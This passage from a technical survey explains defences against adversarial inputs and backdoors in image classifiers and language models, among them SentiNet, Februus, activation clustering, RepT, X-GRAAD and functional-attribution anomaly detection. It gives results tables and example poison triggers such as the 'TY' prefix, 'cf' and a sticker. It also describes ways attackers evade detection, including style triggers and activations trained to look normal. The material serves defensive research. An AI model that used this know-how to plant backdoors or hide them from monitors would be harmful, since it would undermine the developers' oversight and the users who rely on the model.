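The proof works because changing a feature affects only the votes of subsets that contain it. To overturn the result, the attacker must change features that influence many votes, and those features receive high scores. The proof also assumes that the attacker changes only a limited number of features, so it suits attacks that replace a few words in a text but gives no protection against an attack like the one in the linear example, which changes every pixel slightly.

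### What to do with a flagged input

The simplest response to a flagged input is to reject it or pass it to a person. False alarms then reduce the number of correct answers users get on clean data. If a classifier is right on 93% of clean images and the detector rejects 5% of them regardless of whether the classifier is right, users get a correct answer for only 88%. The benefit on attacked data varies widely. The table shows PASA's results on CIFAR-10.

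| Clean images rejected (target) | C&W attacks rejected | PGD attacks (8/255) rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 82.2% | 12.8% |
| 5% | 97.8% | 25.2% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 52.0% |

Attacks are also likely to be rare in ordinary use. If one input in 1,000 is a C&W attack, PASA at a 5% false positive rate would reject about 98 attacks and 4,995 clean images out of every 100,000 inputs. Only about 2% of the rejected images would be adversarial, so a person checking them would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

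A system could instead try to recover the correct label, for example from AmI's second network, whose predictions are supposed to depend on recognisable facial features. Ma and Ye's figures show that this would work poorly on attacked images. At the default setting, the second network gave the correct identity for 4 of the 13 images that had fooled the original network. At the setting that caught every attack, it gave the correct identity for none of 1,320 images.

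It would also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Among images that the original network classified correctly, the second network disagreed on 10 of 4,251 at the default setting and on 92% at the other setting. These images came from failed attacks, so accuracy on unmodified photographs could differ.

Developers can also try to make the model harder to fool in the first place. The penalty that Ross and colleagues used against shortcuts covers only the pixels a person has marked as irrelevant. For robustness, the penalty covers the whole input:

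loss = L(x) + λ · Σ (∂L/∂x_i)²

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the loss can rise by at most about ε · Σ |∂L/∂x_i|, so penalising large gradients limits how much an attacker can raise it. An attribution penalty is similar, but it penalises the difference between the attributions of an input and those of a slightly changed copy. In a linear model, that difference is each pixel's weight times its change, so both penalties shrink the weights.

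In the dog example, suppose the penalty reduces all the background weights to zero and leaves the dog's weights unchanged. The score stays at 5 on the clean image. It is 4.9 instead of −5 on the attacked image, because the attacker can lower it only through the 100 dog pixels.

Accuracy on clean data would fall if the background had been useful, for instance because dogs usually appear on grass. A neural network's gradient can also be small at the training images but large a short distance away, so a low penalty doesn't prove that the model is robust. Developers still have to measure accuracy under strong attacks as well as on clean data. Yang and colleagues note that defences which change a model's training often reduce its accuracy. ML-LOO, SHAP signatures and PASA all leave the classifier unchanged, so their detection rates aren't evidence for or against such penalties.

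## Finding poisoned training examples and backdoor triggers

An attacker who can alter the training data doesn't have to compute a new perturbation for every input. Koh and Liang changed training images to make a network misclassify one chosen test image, whereas a backdoor's trigger works on almost any input.

Suppose an attacker puts a flower sticker on 100 photographs of stop signs, labels them "speed limit" and adds them to the training data. In these photographs, the octagon and the word "stop" are evidence against the assigned label, so the network learns to use the sticker. Unlike the copyright tag on the horses, the sticker has to outweigh strong evidence for another class, so its effect on the output must be large. A heatmap of a stop sign with the sticker therefore tends to concentrate on the sticker.

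Researchers judge a defence by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success is the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in the attacker's class.

### Locating the trigger in an image

Two early defences, SentiNet and Februus, look for the trigger with a heatmap method called Grad-CAM. They are now mainly of historical interest. A late layer of an image network contains many feature maps, each a coarse grid that shows where the network detected one pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly it raises the score of the predicted class:

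heatmap = max(0, Σ_i α_i · a_i)

Here *a_i* is feature map *i*, and α_i is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all its positions. For the stop sign that the network classifies as "speed limit", suppose one map has a value of 5 along the edge of the octagon and a weight of −0.2, and another has a value of 4 at the sticker and a weight of 1.5. The heatmap is 6 at the sticker and zero along the edge, because the weighted sum there is negative.

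A bright spot alone doesn't prove an attack, because ordinary objects also produce bright spots. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, therefore tested what the region does in other images:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and keep the region above 15% of the maximum. Make further versions of the region by subtracting what also supports other likely classes.
2. Paste the region onto 100 clean images and count how many the network now puts in the predicted class.
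3. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the same images and record the network's average confidence.
4. Flag the input if both numbers are unusually high compared with those for clean inputs.

The third step deals with large regions, which can change a prediction just by covering the object. If the network stays confident when noise covers the same area, the region's content must have caused the changed predictions.

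SentiNet caught 99.2% of successful attacks on a face recognition network with a backdoor and wrongly flagged 0.3% of clean images. The attacker had planted that backdoor by changing the network's weights directly. On a road-sign detector with a backdoor from poisoned training data, SentiNet caught 85.0% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 13.1% of clean images. Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to the road-sign detector's coarser heatmaps, which often included parts of the image unrelated to the trigger.

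Chou and colleagues also tried to shrink the heatmap around an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that fools even a network without a backdoor. The patch became less effective as its heatmap faded. An attacker who could change every pixel was able to produce a misleading heatmap, but they excluded such attackers from their defence's scope.

SentiNet only detects attacks, but a self-driving car that detects one still has to decide what the sign means. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore tries to repair the image. It cuts out the region that Grad-CAM marks as most important, and a generative network trained on unlabelled clean images fills in what was probably there. The original classifier then classifies the repaired image. The region has to be filled in because cutting alone lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

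Doan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for each classifier. Every input goes through the repair, with or without a trigger.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images after repair | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% → 90.18% | 90.08% | 100% → 0.25% |
| German road signs | 96.78% → 95.13% | 96.64% | 100% → 0.00% |
| Belgian road signs | 97.04% → 95.60% | 96.98% | 100% → 0.12% |
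| Faces | 91.86% → 91.79% | 91.78% | 100% → 0.00% |

Februus almost eliminated the attacks. On road signs, it lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points, and the classifiers were more accurate on triggered images than on clean ones. This is probably because the most important region of a clean image is part of the sign, while in a triggered image it is only the sticker.

In a harder attack, the trigger was meant to work only on photographs of 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset. Februus reduced the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. Removing larger regions would have reduced it further but also lowered accuracy.

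Both defences rely on the trigger occupying a limited part of the image. An attacker can instead warp the whole image slightly or blend a faint pattern into it, which leaves no region to cut out.

### Separating poisoned examples within a class

A developer who has the training data can look for the poison there, before anyone uses the trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the observation that a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker get the same label for different reasons. Those reasons should be visible in the activations. Their method has four steps:

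1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, and sort them by class.
3. Reduce the activations to a few dimensions and divide each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues propose three tests. The simplest compares the clusters' sizes, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half while poisoned examples formed a smaller cluster. Another uses the silhouette score, which for each example is:

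s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is the example's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the other cluster. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the score is 0.75, which indicates a clear separation. If *a* is 3.6 and *b* is still 4, the score is only 0.1. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspicious if its average score is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

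The most direct test is to train a new network without one cluster, then use it to classify the examples left out. Suppose a cluster contains 200 images labelled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 190 of them as stop signs and 10 as speed limits. The ratio of 10 to 190 is far below the default threshold of 1, so the test marks the cluster as poisoned and identifies stop signs as the original class.

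Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. They poisoned the review data by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. K-means put poisoned and legitimate examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time. A person can check a cluster by looking at a mosaic of its images. The mosaic for one cluster labelled "speed limit" showed stop signs with a sticky note on them.

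These tests can flag useful examples. In the cats-and-dogs dataset, if the ten cats with watermarks form their own cluster, a network trained without them will probably classify them as dogs, and the test will mark them as poisoned. Deleting them would remove the only cats for which the shortcut fails. So a person should inspect a suspicious cluster before deleting it.

Later work found cases where clustering fails. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images, leave poisoned and clean examples poorly separated. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried the silhouette score on backdoors in models that nobody had poisoned. The scores for clean image sets and sets with triggered images overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than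 sets with triggers. Activation clustering may therefore be a poor way to find accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors.

### Whether people can recognise a trigger

SentiNet and Februus use heatmaps without needing a person to interpret them. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined whether explanation tools help people discover backdoors. They planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier, some triggered by a patch and others by a visual style or a natural object.

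Casper and colleagues tried 16 feature attribution methods on images that contained the triggers, but the methods often failed to identify the triggers. A real investigation would be harder because the developer has no triggered images to explain. The team therefore also tested tools that need no examples of the trigger and synthesise images to show what the network responds to. These results don't contradict those for Februus, which only had to remove stickers and similar local triggers, not help a person understand what they were.

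### Tracing a backdoor in a language model

If a language model has already responded to a trigger, developers can look for the training examples that taught it to. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, introduced a method called RepT for this. Influence functions compare gradients with respect to billions of parameters, but RepT compares a much shorter signature from one layer of the model:

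h(z) = [H_last, g_first]

score = cos(h(training example), h(test example))

*H_last* is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the prompt. *g_first* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which shows how that activation would have to change to make the answer more likely. The signature joins the two lists of numbers end to end.

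Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of a set of 5,000 ordinary instructions with answers by adding the prefix "TY" to the prompt and changing the sentiment of the answer. After fine-tuning on this data, three language models showed the planted behaviour on more than 99% of prompts with the prefix, while models fine-tuned on clean data never showed it.

The team measured each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every poisoned example comes before every clean one. A random ranking has an area roughly equal to the fraction of the data that is poisoned. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, including a test with harmful answers and two with planted factual errors.

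| Poison | Share of data | Influence functions | LESS | RepT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "TY" backdoor | 5% | 0.060 | 0.087 | 1.000 |
| Harmful answers | 5% | 0.086 | 0.591 | 1.000 |
| Sodium in place of silver | 10% | 0.518 | 0.250 | 0.988 |
| Korea in place of Canada | 10% | 0.414 | 0.391 | 0.962 |

Influence functions were hardly better than chance on the backdoor, while RepT was almost perfect on all three models. RepT took 22 minutes on the harmful-answer task, compared with 20 hours for influence functions.

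But the backdoor test is unusually easy for a method based on similarity, because the poisoned prompts and the test prompt all start with the same artificial prefix. A developer who had seen one such prompt could find the poisoned examples with a text search for "TY". The results don't show how RepT would handle a trigger with many wordings, such as a topic or a writing style. RepT also needs an example of the bad behaviour, so it helps only after someone has discovered the trigger.

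In their main experiments, Li and colleagues measure retrieval of the poisoned examples but don't retrain the model without them. Deleting the 250 highest-ranked examples would have removed nearly all the poison, so retraining would probably have weakened the backdoor, but they don't report how much of it would have remained.

An experiment with images suggests that simple similarity explains much of this success. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a different small trigger for each class. For each triggered test image, 50 training images contained the same trigger. The table shows the share of these images that each method placed in its top 50.

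| Method | Poisoned images found |
| --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 1.1% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |
| Influence functions | 5.8% |
| Similarity of last-layer activations | 98.5% |
| InfoLoss | 100% |

InfoLoss, the team's own method, estimates how much more uncertain the prediction would become without a given set of training examples. It found every poisoned image, but simply comparing activations did almost as well.

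A method can miss the images that created a backdoor, as TRAK and influence functions did here, and still find images that matter to ordinary predictions. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Tailor and colleagues deleted the training images that each method ranked highest for a clean test image and retrained the network. Deleting TRAK's top-ranked images changed nearly as many predictions as deleting InfoLoss's.

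### Disrupting a trigger word

Developers who download a model often can't inspect its training data, and they may not know of any trigger. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, search each incoming text for a word with too much influence on the prediction. Their method, X-GRAAD, gives each token the score:

(attention received − average attention) × (gradient size ÷ average gradient size)

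The attention a token receives is the total weight that all tokens in the text place on it, averaged over the model's layers and attention heads. The gradient measures how sensitive the predicted class's score is to the token. If a token receives an attention of 3 where the average is 1, and its gradient is four times the average, the token's score is (3 − 1) × 4 = 8. Tokens that receive less attention than average get a negative score.

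X-GRAAD uses the highest token score as the score for the whole text. If this score exceeds a threshold computed from clean texts, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two random characters in the most suspicious words, and the model classifies the altered text. Changing a trigger such as "cf" to "cxf" stops it from working.

The table compares X-GRAAD with three other defences on classifiers of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and news (AG's News). ONION deletes words that make a text improbable under a language model. PURE removes some of the classifier's attention heads and fine-tunes the rest. BadNets and LWS are methods of planting a backdoor. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent.

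| Model, attack and data | Fine-tuning on clean data | ONION | PURE | X-GRAAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, BadNets, SST-2 | 92.5 / 100 | 93.1 / 14.2 | 92.1 / 29.2 | 92.3 / 0.0 |
| BERT, BadNets, AG's News | 94.3 / 93.9 | 94.1 / 3.9 | 94.1 / 16.1 | 94.1 / 0.0 |
| DistilBERT, LWS, SST-2 | 91.8 / 100 | 90.8 / 20.5 | 91.4 / 72.8 | 90.2 / 2.7 |
| ALBERT, BadNets, IMDb | 88.1 / 81.1 | 93.7 / 18.3 | 84.0 / 16.2 | 84.4 / 6.0 |
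| ALBERT, LWS, SST-2 | 92.0 / 98.9 | 92.4 / 15.1 | 91.0 / 17.4 | 81.5 / 20.1 |

On BERT, X-GRAAD reduced attack success to zero for every attack and dataset in the study, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left most of the backdoors in place. ALBERT was harder to defend. In the last row, ONION had higher accuracy and lower attack success than X-GRAAD, although it doesn't use the classifier's internals.

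The threshold may explain part of the lost accuracy, because X-GRAAD alters words in texts that exceed it. Das and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of clean texts exceed it for BERT and DistilBERT, but about 35% do for ALBERT.

Most of the triggers were rare words such as "cf" and "mb", which suit a method that looks for one dominant token. Other attacks use a sentence structure or a style as the trigger, and misspelling one word would leave most of that trigger intact.

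### Comparing an input with trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a detector that checks whether examples the developer trusts can account for a prediction. It doesn't need a suspicious region or word. If the model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a small change to its weights should affect its loss on all ordinary aeroplanes in a similar way. Its loss on a picture that it classifies as an aeroplane because of a trigger should change differently.

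The method makes many small random changes to the weights while keeping the model close to its trained state. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the model's prediction as the label. It then calculates the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example. The numbers below illustrate this with four changes.

| | Losses after four changes | Correlation with trusted aeroplane |
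| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 |
| Clean aeroplane | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 1 |
| Cat with trigger | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0 |

A low correlation with all the trusted examples suggests an attack. The calculation is a form of influence function, but unlike the versions that did poorly at finding poisoned training data, it uses correlation, which ignores the size of the changes in loss. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more, which can distort a score that depends on size.

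They compared the detector with seven other defences on 25 combinations of image dataset and attack, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The measure combines the two usual numbers:

score = (reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

The new detector scored 0.93 on average, and the best older defence scored 0.83. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a defence would score 0.93 if it cut attack success from 100% to 10% and lost four points of accuracy. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the two defences scored 0.63 and 0.59, so neither achieved much.

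For both the new and older detectors, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest score on the test data. This makes the comparison fair, but a developer who doesn't know the attack can't choose a threshold this way. On CIFAR-10, an older defence that prunes neurons did almost as well, scoring 0.931 against 0.938.

In one language model, the trigger was a user biography that described a software engineer, so it didn't depend on any fixed word. The new detector's AUC was 0.982, while the best of four detectors based on activations reached 0.761. The team also trained a model to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The new detector scored 1.000 on this model, and the best of the others scored 0.910.

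This robustness is an advantage over activation clustering and similar methods, which an attacker can evade by disguising the activations. But the detector takes more computation, and it requires examples for which the developer trusts the model's reasons as well as its answers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using theirs only on suspicious inputs.

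### How researchers test backdoor defences

High scores on a few familiar attacks can give a false impression of security. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. It reports that 73% of them tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. The newest of the five most commonly used attacks dates from 2021.

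Abad and colleagues also tested 15 defences against five attacks on three image datasets. Many that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet, either leaving the backdoor active or destroying the classifier's accuracy. Only Metasift did well on ImageNet, keeping attack success below 1% and accuracy at about 71%. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced accuracy to 12.6% even when there was no backdoor.

The team used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have produced better results. They didn't test SentiNet, Februus or activation clustering, but their criticism still applies to much of the evidence for explanation-based defences, which comes largely from small datasets and triggers that are easy to isolate.

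Inspecting or diluting training data does not always protect a model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) found that adding clean data can make a poison more effective.
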